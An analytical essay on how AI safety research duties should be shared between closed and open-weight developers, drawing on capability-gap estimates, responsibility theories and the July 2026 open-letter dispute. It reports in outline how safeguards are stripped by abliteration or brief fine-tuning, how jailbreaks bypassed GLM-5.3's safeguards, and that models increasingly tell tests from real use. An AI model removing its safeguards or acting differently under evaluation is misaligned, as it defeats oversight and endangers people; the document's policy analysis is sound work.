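# Dividing responsibility for AI safety research between closed and open developers

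## Closed models, open-weight models and the safety work to be shared out

The companies that build the most capable AI models release them in different ways. Some, including Anthropic, keep their models on servers they control and sell access. Others, such as the Chinese companies Z.ai and Moonshot, publish their models' weights for anyone to download. Both groups depend on safety research, meaning work that finds out how models can cause harm or develops ways to prevent it, rather than work that applies known precautions to a company's own product. Much of this research is useful well beyond the company that pays for it, and there is no agreement on who should do which part.

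### Weights and the businesses that handle them

A trained language model consists of numbers called weights, usually many billions of them. Training adjusts the weights until the model predicts text well, and later rounds of training shape how it answers. After training, the weights hold everything the model has learned, and anyone with a copy of them and enough computing hardware can run the model. Hedlin (2026) notes in *US Leadership on Open-Weight Models is Key to Global AI Safety* that some downloadable models need specialised machines while others run on a personal device.

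The developer of a closed model keeps its weights private, so other people can use the model only through an app or an API (an interface that lets one program send requests to another). An open-weight model has weights that anyone can download, run and modify. An open-source model must also come with its code, adequate information on its training data and a permissive licence. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, lists Google's Gemma 4 and Meta's Llama 2 as open-weight models with restrictions on their use, so neither is open-source by this definition.

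A closed laboratory trains its strongest models, runs them on its own servers and can see the requests that come in. An open-weight developer trains a model and publishes the weights, though it may also sell access to a copy it runs itself. Users often get the model through a host, which is either a repository that stores the files for download or an inference provider that runs the model on its own machines and charges customers for the output.

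Users can download an open-weight model from a repository and run it without an inference provider. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) did this when it tested GLM-5.2, a Z.ai model from June 2026. According to its *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), CAISI downloaded the weights from Hugging Face, ran the model on its own cloud servers, and sent nothing to Z.ai or any other provider. CAISI warns that tests through a provider's service might give different results, especially on safeguards, presumably because providers can add their own filters. Inference providers handle a lot of traffic. *Are Open Models Catching Up?* (Cloutier, Kan and colleagues, 2026) reports that one of them, Fireworks, processes over 40 trillion tokens (fragments of words) a day, twice what OpenAI's API handled at the end of March 2026.

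Several of the largest companies release both closed and open-weight models. OpenAI sells GPT-5.5 through its API and published the weights of gpt-oss-120b in August 2025. Google keeps Gemini closed but releases the weights of Gemma. Meta became known in this field for its open-weight Llama models, then kept Muse Spark closed at its launch in April 2026, and has since published a version for download, as The Indian Express' *Meta's open-weight gambit points to AI's changing global play* describes. Alibaba publishes the weights of some Qwen models and offers others only through its API. It is therefore difficult to divide duties by sorting these four companies into two groups, and easier to assign the duties to each release.

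### The safety work at each stage

Z.ai released GLM-5.3 in August 2026. The model is a convenient example of how a model gets from training data to use, because several outside groups tested it and Z.ai made a visible decision about when to publish.

Safety work can start before a model is trained. Developers gather huge quantities of text from the web and can filter out material on, say, biological weapons, so that the finished model contains little information about them. *Managing risks from increasingly capable open-weight AI systems*, from the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), ranks data selection as one of the two most important techniques for open-weight models. In AISI's experiments with the University of Oxford and EleutherAI, a non-profit research group, filtering was over ten times more effective than defences added after training at resisting later attempts to train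 harmful knowledge into the model. But filters make mistakes, and removing text can lower the quality of the remaining data. Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Meta have all reported some filtering, but outsiders do not know how well it works.

After the main training comes fine-tuning, which is further training on a smaller set of data to change the model's behaviour. Developers use it to teach models to refuse harmful requests. A safeguard is any measure that makes a model less likely to cause harm, and refusal is a weak one once an attacker has the weights. The research problem at this stage is tamper resistance, or how well a safeguard survives when someone tries to train it away. So far safeguards survive badly, and AISI reports that a few dozen training examples and a few minutes are enough to undo current methods. Anthropic's researchers tested GLM-5.3 with "abliteration", which alters the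 weights to suppress refusals, and Kumari (2026), in *Anthropic's GLM-5.3 concerns put US-China, open AI debate back in focus*, writes that the altered model still performed most of its normal tasks.

The developer then has to test what harmful tasks the model can do and how easily its safeguards give way. If the weights are going to be public, testing the model as it stands is not enough, since some users will modify it. AISI's other top-ranked technique is therefore an audit with full access to the weights, in which the auditors fine-tune the model for harm and measure how harmful they can make it. Evaluation has also become less reliable in general. The second International AI Safety Report (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) observes that models now more often distinguish a test from real use, so tests could miss dangerous abilities. Outsiders did much of the published testing of Z.ai's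 models. CAISI noted that Z.ai had reported no results of its own on GLM-5.2's cyber abilities, safeguards or resistance to hijacking.

The developer next decides whether to release the model, to whom, in what form and when. There are many steps between fully closed and fully open, and a developer can move through them gradually, watching what users do at each one. For example, Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reported in mid-August that Z.ai would hold back GLM-5.3's weights for two weeks because the model was so good at finding and exploiting security flaws, and would use the time to test and strengthen its controls.

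Once a model is in use, someone has to monitor it for misuse. This includes checking who the customers are, running classifiers (smaller programs that flag dangerous requests or answers) and marking the model's output so that investigators can trace it. The first two depend on control over the machine that runs the model. Z.ai can monitor customers of its own API, and an inference provider can monitor its customers, but neither can see what happens when someone runs the model on a private server.

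When responding to an incident, a closed laboratory can ban the account involved, patch the safeguard that failed or take the model offline. An open-weight developer can stop further downloads from its own page and publish a safer replacement in the hope that users switch. Neither measure affects copies that people already have, but AISI thinks both are worth taking because they slow the spread of a harmful model.

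### What cannot be undone

The dispute over who is responsible for what comes largely from those last two stages. The developer of a closed model can monitor it, update its safeguards, control access and withdraw it for as long as the developer runs it. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* describes these options as permanently lost once weights are public, because anyone can remove the safeguards, copy the files and run them where the developer can't monitor them.

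A laboratory that underestimates how dangerous a closed model is can discover the mistake after release and act on it. An open-weight developer can't recall its weights, so it has to find such mistakes before release. This makes evaluation and data selection much more useful to it than to a closed developer, and monitoring much less useful. How much the permanence matters depends on what the model can do, since permanently releasing a weak model poses little danger.

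The permanence of published weights also has benefits. A hospital or software firm that holds the weights can keep its data in-house, adapt the model to its own work, and rely on the provider not to change or retire it. Outsiders can also inspect and attack the model without asking permission. Some safety research needs this access, including part of the work of AISI's Model Transparency team. With a closed model, outside researchers get only the access the laboratory chooses to grant, though the laboratory has better tools for controlling how the model is used.

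### How far open-weight models trail

Open-weight models are months behind closed ones. If they were many years behind, closed laboratories could reasonably leave their safety to others. Recent estimates of the gap come from AISI, CAISI, Epoch AI and the machine-learning writer and researcher Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*. Epoch AI's estimates appear in *Open-weight models*, a running collection of its findings, and in Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*.

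| Source and date | What it compares | Gap |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, October 2025 | General ability, average since January 2023 | 3 months |
| Epoch AI, May 2026 | General ability, average since January 2026 | 4 months |
| CAISI, July 2026 | GLM-5.2, general ability | 6 months |
| CAISI, July 2026 | GLM-5.2, cyber ability | 4 months |
| AISI, July 2026 | GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, cyber ability | 4 to 7 months |
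| Barry, October 2026 | GLM-5.3, cyber ability | 6 to 7 months |
| Raschka, December 2026 | Kimi K3.1 Pro, general ability | 3 months |

The estimates look more alike than the methods used to produce them. For its May figure, Epoch AI used an index that combines scores from many benchmarks (standard sets of test questions or tasks). For each day from 1 January to 28 May 2026, it took the best open-weight model available and found the latest date on which the leading model was not clearly better. To account for uncertainty in the index, it redrew the benchmark results at random many times, recalculated the scores each time, and counted the open-weight model as level if it came out ahead in at least 5% of the redraws. This is a generous test, and requiring the open-weight model to have the higher central estimate increases the average gap from four months to six. In index points, the gap is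 8 (90% confidence interval 7 to 11), about the difference between GPT-5, which OpenAI released in August 2025, and GPT-5.5, which followed in April 2026.

Epoch AI gives two reasons why even this may be too small. Closed laboratories do not always release their best models, and open-weight models tend to do worse on private benchmarks, whose questions developers cannot see. A 2026 tally of 17 benchmarks suggests that the second effect is large. It measured the time between the first closed model passing a given score on each benchmark and the first open-weight model doing so. The gap was 4 to 6 months on the public tests and 8 to 10 months on the private ones. Part of the difference could be an artefact, because some testers keep their questions secret by running Chinese models through outside inference providers, where a faulty set-up would lower the scores. It is more likely that open-weight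 developers train harder for the tests they can see. If so, the gap on private tests is the better guide to how far open-weight models lag on unfamiliar work.

AISI measured only cyber abilities, in two ways. On 70 short tasks, with five attempts at each, GLM-5.2 matched Claude Opus 4.6, a closed model four months older. AISI also ran simulated attacks on whole networks, including one of 32 steps that would take a human expert about 20 hours. In these attacks, GLM-5.2 got only as far as Claude Opus 4.5, which was nearly seven months older. AISI treats the network result as weaker evidence because there were few simulations and none had active defenders. AISI also made no special effort to get the best out of the open-weight models, so their true level may be slightly higher. The open-weight models were also cheaper. One network run cost about $85 with either Claude model, $46 with GLM-5.2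 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro.

The newest figure for the lag between open-weight and closed models is Raschka's, from 3 December 2026. Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro, the leading open-weight model, had a score that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 had reached 93 days earlier. The lag was 64 days when Moonshot published the weights on 4 November, and it will keep growing by a day each day until a better open-weight model comes out, so any single figure depends partly on when it is measured. The best American open-weight model, Amazon Ergo, was 177 days behind.

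It is harder to say whether the gap is closing. AISI found that the cyber gap, which was 6 to 10 months through most of 2025, had narrowed, while Epoch AI's general figure rose slightly. Tom's Hardware's *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* reports an estimate that the Chinese developers could fall nine months behind. It cites tighter controls on chips and stronger defences against distillation, the practice of training one model on the outputs of another. A single strong release could prove this projection wrong. About six months, give or take a few, seems a reasonable figure to plan with.

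### What a gap of months means for safety work

In April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, which could build complete cyberattack tools on its own, and at first limited access to trusted defenders. *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, an Anthropic assessment by Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026), reports that these defenders used it to find more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in important software. By the end of the summer, GLM-5.3 was available for download. Kumari reports that in Anthropic's tests on Chrome's JavaScript engine, GLM-5.3 produced working exploits in 50 of 410 attempts, compared with 56 of 410 for Mythos Preview.

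Anthropic competes with Z.ai, and one benchmark does not show that two models are equal. Barry's broader index still puts GLM-5.3 six to seven months behind. But Epoch AI's own tests support the benchmark result. In them, GLM-5.3 used public Firefox security fixes that had not yet reached users to build working attacks on six releases of the browser, for roughly $1,000 each.

The safeguards had not kept pace. Fasano and colleagues used simple techniques to get past GLM-5.3's safeguards between 64% and 100% of the time, and the same techniques never worked on Claude models when those models' safeguards were switched on. So when a closed laboratory discovers what its newest model can do, it also learns something about models that anyone will soon be able to download and that may have much weaker safeguards. Some findings will not carry over, because some flaws come from one company's way of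 training. For the findings that do, the estimates above leave about three to ten months to act, and longer if the laboratory made the discovery before releasing its own model.

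## Choosing the ground on which duties are assigned

Closed laboratories tend to learn what the next open-weight models will be able to do a few months before anyone can download them. Deciding who should use those months, and who should pay, requires a ground of responsibility, meaning a reason to assign a duty to one party rather than another. Philosophers have debated such grounds for decades, mostly in relation to climate change, poverty and factory work. Four of them apply to AI developers: control over the model, contribution to the risk, capacity to help, and benefit received. These grounds often lead to different assignments of duty, and a small example quantifies the difference.

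### Why companies fund too little safety research

A published safety method is a public good, because many companies can use it without using it up and it is hard to exclude those who did not pay for it. The company that does the research pays the whole cost but gets only part of the value. It may therefore turn down research whose total value to everyone is well above its cost.

In a hypothetical example, developers A and B are closed laboratories, while C and D publish their weights. A basic safeguard would cost 10 to develop. It would be worth 6 each to A and B, but nothing to C and D, because their users can remove it. The total value of 12 exceeds the cost, but either A or B would lose 4 by paying for the safeguard alone. If they split the cost equally, each pays 5 and gains 1. Two companies could plausibly agree to this, although each has a reason to understate the safeguard's value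 to it so that it pays less.

Now suppose that a durable version, which survives the release of the weights, would cost 8 more. It would be worth 6 each to C and D but add nothing for A and B, whose users never get the weights. Again, the total value of 12 exceeds the cost, but nobody will pay alone, since either C or D would lose 2 by doing so.

The basic safeguard should cause little argument. A and B run the models it protects, gain from it and have most of the money, so almost any ground would have them pay for it. The durable version is much harder to assign, because C and D release the models and gain from the work, but A and B still have most of the money. This is the part of the example that resembles the real dispute, because tamper resistance is the main thing that open-weight models lack and closed models don't need.

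The figures leave out benefits to the public. A hospital gains a great deal when a safeguard prevents an attack on it, and it pays nothing for that protection, so both versions are worth more to society than to the developers alone. Treating the durable version as worth nothing to A and B is also a simplification, because a disaster involving an open-weight model could hurt their customers or lead to new rules for the whole industry.

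### Control over the model

If duties are assigned by control, C and D each pay 4 for the durable version and end up 2 better off. People assign blame in everyday life by similar reasoning. *Designing Responsibility* (Thompson, 2017) sets out the standard view that people are responsible for an outcome if their acts or omissions helped to cause it and they did not act in ignorance or under compulsion, meaning they could have done otherwise. On this ground, a closed laboratory's duties last as long as it runs the model, while most of an open-weight developer's duties fall before release.

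This seems to let a developer shed its duties by publishing a model's weights, since it can then truthfully say that it no longer controls them. Thompson's treatment of excuses answers most of this worry. Officials who say they had no choice usually mean that they disliked the choices they had, like Aristotle's sea captain, who must throw the cargo overboard or lose the ship. Ignorance is no excuse either if it comes from negligence. To be responsible for a mistake, an executive need not have foreseen that particular mistake, only that mistakes of that kind were likely. Publishing weights is a choice, and since AISI has reported that a few minutes of training can undo current safeguards, a developer should expect users to undo them.

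A more serious weakness is that controlling an existing model does not make a developer able to invent new safety methods. C and D control whether their weights are released, but they may not be able to invent a durable safeguard. Suppose the four developers have budgets of 50, 30, 15 and 5. Paying 4 would then take over a quarter of C's budget and four-fifths of D's. If duties were assigned strictly by control, D would probably have to publish nothing. Some people would accept that result for a dangerous model, but as a general rule it would leave publishing to rich companies and do some harm to the users and researchers who rely on smaller ones.

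Several businesses may also control different steps. For example, someone may download a model from a repository, train away its refusals and upload the altered copy, which a stranger then uses through an inference provider to attack a company. The developer, the repository, the person who altered the model, the provider and the attacker each controlled a step. This is an example of what Thompson (1980), in *Moral Responsibility of Public Officials*, called the problem of many hands, in which so many people contribute to a result that it is difficult to hold any of them responsible. The philosophers Braham and van Hees distinguish two forms of the problem. One is a responsibility void, in which nobody is responsible for the outcome, and the other is fragmentation, in which different people are responsible for different features of it. The open-weight chain looks more like fragmentation, since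 each business can still answer for its own step.

Thompson proposes spending less effort on finding culprits after something goes wrong and more on appointing overseers beforehand. These overseers should watch how an organisation works and correct it, and if they fail, everyone knows whom to blame. They need to be both independent and well informed, which is difficult because the knowledge usually comes from being close to insiders. AI has the same difficulty, since the staff of a closed laboratory know the most about its newest model but are the least independent judges of it.

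### Contribution to the risk

The "polluter pays" principle assigns duties by contribution, so whoever causes a harm should bear the cost of putting it right. Critics of open-weight developers often appeal to contribution, since publishing a model that is good at hacking gives anyone a hacking tool. But closed laboratories contribute too. They usually build the first model with a dangerous ability, which shows others that it is possible. If the accusations of distillation are right, their models' answers also helped train some open-weight models.

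Miller (2008), in *Global Justice and Climate Change*, accepts that polluters should pay but doubts that countries owe much for their early emissions. Before about 1985, emitters had little reason to know that they were warming the planet. More importantly, he thinks those emissions alone would have done limited damage, perhaps raising temperatures by no more than 1°C, and became dangerous mainly in combination with later emissions. In his view, once the need for an agreement between countries was widely recognised, carrying on regardless was a form of harm, and countries that did so should bear a heavier share.

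The political theorist Joseph Chan answers Miller with the case of a tree trunk that has fallen across a ravine. One group has long used it as a bridge for trade, while another has crossed only occasionally for medical help. When the second group starts to trade too, the trunk turns out to be so worn that it needs replacing. Chan thinks the long-time traders should pay most of the cost. Miller replies that this is right only if every crossing wore the trunk down a little. If it would have lasted indefinitely under the old pattern of use, the groups should share the cost, perhaps according to how much each expects to use the new bridge.

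By Miller's reasoning, the developers of early open-weight models owe little for them, because those models were too weak to add much danger. A developer owes more if it now publishes a model with strong cyber abilities, knowing how easily users can remove its safeguards. A closed laboratory also owes more if it keeps extending those abilities while knowing that open-weight models will match them within months. The AI equivalent of 1985 is debatable, but it is hard to place it later than 2026.

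In some cases, open-weight developers can reasonably reply that the marginal risk of their release is small. Marginal risk is the harm that a release adds beyond what existing models and other sources already make possible. If an equally capable model is already available for download, one more may change very little. But this reply can become an excuse that Thompson rejects, which is that someone else would have done it anyway. If every member of a group can say that, accepting it from one means accepting it from all, and nobody is responsible. He therefore counts an act as a cause if it would have been necessary for the outcome in the absence of any other sufficient cause. Low marginal risk seems a sensible reason to permit a release, but it is a poor reason to excuse the developer from helping to pay for research into a danger that it and its rivals create together. Closed laboratories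 use the same excuse when they say they must keep racing because others will.

Sometimes nobody can trace who contributed what. Young (2005), in *Responsibility and Global Justice*, discusses clothing made in sweatshops. One American retailer, J.C. Penney, had contracts with over 2,000 suppliers in more than 80 countries. A manager who beats workers or breaks labour law is guilty in the ordinary way, and Young wants to keep what she calls the liability model for such cases. But the factory owner may be close to insolvency and under pressure from exporters, who are under pressure from the retailers. Under her social connection model, everyone whose actions feed the process also shares a duty to change it, without necessarily being to blame. This duty is forward-looking, and people can discharge it only by acting together. Young also thinks blaming people is often a bad tactic, because those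 who feel accused look for someone else to accuse.

That fairly describes much of the argument between closed and open developers. On Young's model, A and B can't dismiss the durable safeguard as somebody else's business, and C and D can't put all the blame on the companies that started the race. But Young doesn't explain how to divide the 8. She allows that shares may be unequal and names the power to influence the process as an important factor, but leaves the rest to later work. Her theory also concerns injustices that are already happening, whereas much of the danger from AI is still a forecast.

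### Capacity to help

Dividing responsibility by capacity gives nearly the opposite result from dividing it by control. If the four developers pay for the durable version in proportion to their budgets, A pays 4, B pays 2.4, C pays 1.2 and D pays 0.4. A and B together pay 6.4 of the 8 for something that has no private value to them.

The case for assigning duties by ability to help starts from the harm rather than its cause. Miller's *Distributing Responsibilities* (2001) uses the term "remedial responsibility" for a special obligation to put a bad situation right. *Rethinking Remedial Responsibilities* (Brooks, 2011) quotes the idea behind it, that letting suffering continue when someone could relieve it is morally intolerable, so somebody must be made responsible. The obvious candidate is whoever is best able to help, such as the strongest swimmer on the beach when a child is drowning,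 even if someone else left the child alone.

Miller noticed that capacity mixes up how effective a helper would be with how much of a burden helping would be. The strongest swimmer may also be fearful and find a rescue very distressing. Ballivian (2019), in *The Capacity to Aid*, thinks that burden is not part of capacity. A bystander in work clothes can save the child just as well as one in a swimsuit, and has just as strong a duty, even though the clothes will be ruined. This is persuasive for a five-minute rescue, but less so for a research programme that lasts years, where the argument is mostly about who bears the burden.

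The distinction is useful for AI because the developers with the most money may not be the most effective at the research. Closed laboratories have large staffs and ample computing power, and they see dangerous abilities early. But AISI's work on filtering training data, which gave some of the best results so far on tamper resistance, was a collaboration with a university and a non-profit. A and B could therefore provide most of the money while others did most of the work. Closed developers also don't always have more capacity than open ones. Google, Meta, Amazon and Alibaba are all wealthy, and they all publish weights.

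Miller would probably resist charging companies in proportion to their budgets, which is only one way to measure cost. For climate change, he proposes equal sacrifice. Countries with widespread poverty are exempt, and every other country bears the same cost per head, measured as the economic growth it gives up by cutting emissions in the cheapest way. He rejects schemes that charge rich countries more simply for being rich, since their citizens may feel that they earned their wealth. It is not clear what would count as a "head" for a company. The exemption is easier to apply to companies, and D would qualify for it.

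A and B can object that this ground punishes them for success and makes them fix problems that C and D caused. It also weakens C's reason to hire its own safety staff, if A will pay. In *Cosmopolitanism and Distributing Responsibilities*, Brooks makes the related objection that Miller's wider theory can leave a state that caused the suffering with no duty to remedy it. Williams, in *Ranking Agents of Justice*, finds capacity too simple as the sole test of when a corporation should step in.

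C and D may not pay even if they ought to. Miller concludes that when some countries cheat on a fair climate agreement, each of the others still owes its own full share. He argues that doing less would harm the victims and start a race to the bottom, while doing more would be unfair and would encourage the cheats to do even less. He allows an exception if disaster is close, when the consequences may outweigh fairness between the parties. *Slack Taking and Burden Dumping* (Finley 2023) describes a long dispute in which Peter Singer and Peter Unger hold, by contrast, that people have stringent duties to do more when others do less.

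Miller's answer assumes that an agreement has already fixed everyone's share, but AI developers have no such agreement. The exception may matter more than the rule here, because a laboratory that believes a catastrophe is near has a strong reason to pay for the durable safeguard, even if it thinks someone else should. The companies that warn most strongly about open-weight models therefore have the weakest excuse for not doing the work.

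### Benefit received

The last ground assigns duties to those who benefit. *Economic Misery, Ecological Unsustainability, and the Remedial Responsibility of the Global Affluent* (Iwaki, 2024) cites Henry Shue's environmental version, in which rich countries should bear burdens at least as large as the unfair advantage they took. For the durable safeguard alone, assigning duties by benefit gives the same result as assigning them by control, because C and D gain equally and so contribute 4 each.

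The answers differ once the basic safeguard is counted too. The durable version costs only 8 because A and B have already spent 10 on the basic one. Starting from nothing, C and D would have to pay 18 for something worth 12 to them, and would sensibly refuse. If all four share the 18 according to benefit, each pays 4.5 and gains 1.5. A and B then pay a little less than they would have alone, and C and D pay a little more than 4 each. On this view, open-weight developers owe something for the published research they build on, and closed laboratories would owe something when they learn from outsiders' experiments on open-weight models.

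In a complicated system, it is next to impossible to work out how much each party contributes or gains, which Iwaki calls the disentanglement problem. He suggests that the parties could treat contribution and benefit as the reason they have a strong duty, then divide the work by what each can do. This suits safety research because a company's budget is much easier to estimate than its gain from a method that does not exist yet. Basing duties on benefit also extends them well beyond developers. Chip makers and hosts earn money from open-weight models, and the public gains most from any harm avoided, which is a good argument for funding part of the research through taxes.

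### Using more than one ground

No single ground works well in every case, and duties can be assigned on more than one. In *Distributing States' Duties*, Collins describes five teenagers who earn money by moving furniture. One of them, Tim, chats instead of watching his feet and drops a bookcase on a child. All five should lift it at once, each as hard as they can. But Collins thinks Tim should pay the medical bill if the duty to pay comes purely from his carelessness. A group can thus divide an urgent task by capacity and the later costs by fault.

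When several grounds apply together, Collins first assigns each ground a portion of the cost according to its importance, then divides each portion among the members according to how far that ground applies to them. In her example, wrongdoing counts twice as much as capacity, so it determines how about 67% of the cost is divided. The table applies the same weights to the durable safeguard, with control replacing wrongdoing.

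| | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Budget | 50 | 30 | 15 | 5 |
| Value of the durable version | 0 | 0 | 6 | 6 |
| Payment by control | 0 | 0 | 4 | 4 |
| Payment by capacity | 4 | 2.4 | 1.2 | 0.4 |
| Two-thirds control, one-third capacity | 1.3 | 0.8 | 3.1 | 2.8 |

Collins designed the method for members of a group that already has a duty, such as a state, and rival companies are not a group in that sense. The arithmetic also doesn't justify the weights. Still, the method makes people state how much each ground should count, which is better than having each side cite the ground it prefers. A reasonable starting point is to assign work on a developer's own model by control, because nobody else can do it, and to give capacity a large weight for research that many developers need. Where someone can show a particular contribution, such as unlawful distillation, the party responsible should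 bear a larger share.

### The July 2026 letter and Anthropic's reply

Miller observes that parties to climate negotiations tend to choose whichever principle of fairness suits them, but he does not think this makes the principles worthless. A country that argues from principle has to give up its most selfish proposals, since it can't openly suggest that everyone else should act while it does nothing. His point is useful for reading two statements from July 2026.

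Kimi K3, a Chinese open-weight model, prompted the dispute by coming close to the leading American models at a fraction of the cost. Axios' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says he does not support open-weight AI ban* reports that the Trump administration was considering action against open models, including sanctions on Chinese laboratories accused of distillation. Nvidia's open letter *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), dated 24 July, urged the government not to restrict open models. Its 25 initial signatories included Microsoft, Meta, IBM, Mistral and Hugging Face, and Google and OpenAI signed within days. By 2 August the letter had 235 signatories, including Amazon, according to Willison's *Open letters about AI development* (2026), but Anthropic had not signed.

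The letter is largely an argument from capacity. Its signatories say that when weights are public, many researchers can examine a model, find its weaknesses and develop safeguards, much as programmers did with open-source software. They also want defenders to have models as capable as the attackers'. They accept that developers can't control weights after release and that altered versions are hard to trace or reverse. But they assign the safety work to a community rather than to a named party, which raises the problem of many hands again. The nearest they come to a funding plan is to ask policymakers to expand access to computing power and invest in shared datasets, tools and evaluation methods.

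The evidence so far supports about half of what the signatories claim. Outsiders have learned a great deal from open-weight models, including how badly their safeguards hold up, but have produced far fewer lasting repairs. The comparison with software is also weaker than it looks, because the person endangered by a software security flaw is usually the one who installs the fix, while the person who would need to install a fix for a dangerous model may be the attacker.

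In a reply published by Anthropic on 27 July, its chief executive, Dario Amodei, writes that the company has never advocated a ban on open-weight models and calls those without dangerous capabilities a public good. He argues that banning American businesses from using open-weight models would not stop attackers, who are unlikely to be legitimate American businesses. He wants tighter controls on chips going to China, action against large-scale distillation, and mandatory safety tests before release for all sufficiently capable models, open or closed. Less capable models, such as those from start-ups and universities, would be exempt.

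Under this proposal, the duty to test a model depends on what it can do, regardless of how its developer releases it. Amodei thinks open-weight models may well be riskier, since developers can't monitor or withdraw them, but he wants tests to determine whether they are. He also rejects the assumption that openness favours defenders. He fears that in biology a capable model might help someone turn a virus into a weapon quickly, while the defence would take years even in the best case, as with the American programme to develop and distribute Covid-19 vaccines. Cyber defence can move faster, but not always fast enough, as Epoch AI's Firefox tests of GLM-5.3 showed.

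Both sides have money at stake. Nvidia and Dell sell the hardware that runs open-weight models, Hugging Face distributes them, Meta and Mistral make them, and many of the other signatories can use them in place of more expensive closed ones. Anthropic sells access to closed models, and cheap open-weight rivals threaten that business. Axios notes that David Sacks, a White House adviser on AI, was among those who accused the company of using safety to defend its business model. Amodei acknowledges that a ban would shield American AI companies from competition but says this was never his goal. His opposition to a ban counts in his favour, though his measures on chips and distillation would still hold back some of Anthropic's competitors. Commercial interest doesn't fully explain the two sides' positions, since OpenAI and Google signed the letter and sell closed models, though they also publish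 some open-weight ones.

The signatories' best answer to Amodei is that outsiders can test open-weight models much more thoroughly and without the developer's permission, as CAISI did with GLM-5.2. The letter also points out that closed models can fail in ways outsiders cannot detect, and that relying on a few of them creates single points of failure. Amodei's best answer is that if someone finds a flaw, developers cannot recall the copies people already have, so testing has to come before release, however many people examine the model afterwards.

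Neither statement covers who should pay for the durable safeguard. Amodei comes closer by mentioning research by AE Studio and Anthropic on training models in parts, so that developers might remove dangerous knowledge before release. Anthropic, a closed laboratory, is paying for work that mainly helps open-weight developers, as assigning duties by capacity would suggest, but Amodei does not present this as a duty.

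His testing proposal could change who is willing to pay, depending on what happens to a model that fails. Suppose C may not publish its weights until a safeguard survives attempts to remove it, and publishing is worth 20 to C. The durable version is then worth 20 to C instead of 6, and C would pay the whole 8 alone. D might value publication just as highly, but with a budget of 5 it would have to find a partner or keep its weights private.

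## Sorting the research by who is able to do it

Safety research ranges from work that almost anyone could do to work that only one company could do. Developing a durable safeguard requires a model's weights as well as money, because someone has to train the model, try to break the safeguard and train the model again. Other research requires things that outsiders often can't buy, such as a closed laboratory's records of what its customers asked.

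### Six kinds of access

The most basic kind of access is prompting, or sending a model text and reading its answer. Anyone with an account can do this, and it is enough to find many jailbreaks (prompts that get a model to ignore its safeguards). Researchers have to fine-tune a model to measure how dangerous malicious users could make it. To explain its behaviour, they usually need its weights and activations (the numbers a model computes as it processes a text). They also need the training data to trace a behaviour to its origin. Studying misuse requires records of real user traffic, and testing a model before release requires early access to it.

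Researchers often shorten this list to black-box, grey-box and white-box access, but they disagree about what grey-box means. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2026) counts fine-tuning on custom data as grey-box. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) puts such fine-tuning in a separate "outside-the-box" category, together with training data, source code and logs. In *AI Forensics Across White-, Grey-, and Black-Box Access* (2026), which covers incident investigations, the typical grey-box investigator is a business that runs someone else's model and has the logs but not the weights. A company that promised "grey-box access" could mean any of these, so an agreement should specify what the access includes.

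Publishing a model's weights lets outsiders prompt, fine-tune and inspect the model, but doesn't give them the training data or any record of how people use it. According to *Frontier AI Auditing*, outsiders can often only prompt a closed model through an API, although some laboratories have begun to admit outside evaluators.

### What researchers do with weights

*The Use of Open Models in Research* (Miller, Hoffmann and Gelles, 2025), from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), provides the best count of how researchers use these kinds of access. For each of eight families of open-weight models, from GPT-2 to Llama 3, it reviews up to 100 of the most cited papers that name a model from that family in the title or abstract. Of these 557 papers, 258 used a model in a way that required its weights (242 of 516 without duplicates). For comparison, it also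 reviews about 200 papers that name closed models, 137 of which used one.

They sorted the uses into eight types. Five require access to model weights, two mostly do, and one doesn't. The percentages add up to more than 100 because many papers fall under more than one type.

| Use | Requires weights? | Share of the 258 papers |
|---|---|---|
| Continued pretraining (adding general knowledge with a large body of text) | Yes | 8% |
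| Compression (making a model smaller or cheaper to run) | Yes | 27% |
| Combination (merging models or their parts) | Yes | 8% |
| Hardware benchmarking (testing models on different machines) | Yes | 1% |
| Other modification | Yes | 16% |
| Fine-tuning | Mostly | 67% |
| Examination of internals | Mostly | 27% |
| Prompting | No | Not counted |

Researchers mostly just prompted closed models. The main search found 129 papers that used GPT-4 or Claude 3, and all of them involved prompting but none involved fine-tuning those models. The team then looked for examples of fine-tuning and found eight papers that had fine-tuned OpenAI's older GPT-3 models through its API. OpenAI's service accepted at most 512 megabytes of training data, down from a gigabyte earlier in the project. It offered only a few settings and did not show the model's internals.

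The figure of 258 out of 557 papers, or 46%, doesn't measure how much AI research needs weights. Many of the other papers only mentioned a model, and the team deliberately left out those that only prompted one. The papers also date from 2019 to 2024, so they don't cover research with the latest models or APIs. Most importantly, the sample is of research in general, not safety research. Compression and hardware benchmarking mainly make models cheaper to run, and a safety researcher could often do without them.

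Fine-tuning and examination are probably the uses that matter most for safety. They are also the two that closed laboratories could partly support without publishing anything. One group in the sample weakened GPT-3.5 Turbo's refusals by fine-tuning it on a handful of harmful examples through OpenAI's API. Miller and colleagues at CSET think laboratories could offer outside researchers much more through their APIs but hold back to protect their intellectual property and revenue.

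Universities would gain most from wider access. About 87% of the open-model papers had an author at an educational institution and 50% had one at a company, though academics are also more likely to publish their work.

### What outsiders cannot infer from a closed model

Even when a study technically requires only prompting, its results may not support the conclusions that researchers want to draw. *How Open Must Language Models be to Enable Reliable Scientific Inference?* (Michaelov, Arnett and colleagues, 2026) describes three reasons.

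Experiments on closed models can be hard to repeat because a company can change a model without telling anyone, or withdraw it. On one test of recognising prime numbers, the scores of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 changed by up to 60% between March and June 2023. Nobody can repeat the GPT-3.5 part of the test now, because both versions of that model are gone.

A second difficulty is credit assignment, or working out which part of a product caused a result. The product that answers a prompt may include hidden instructions, filters, a search engine and more than one model. If it refuses to explain how to make a poison, an outsider can't tell whether the model refused or a filter blocked the answer. This matters for safety because a filter protects only the company's own service, while a finding about the model might help other developers.

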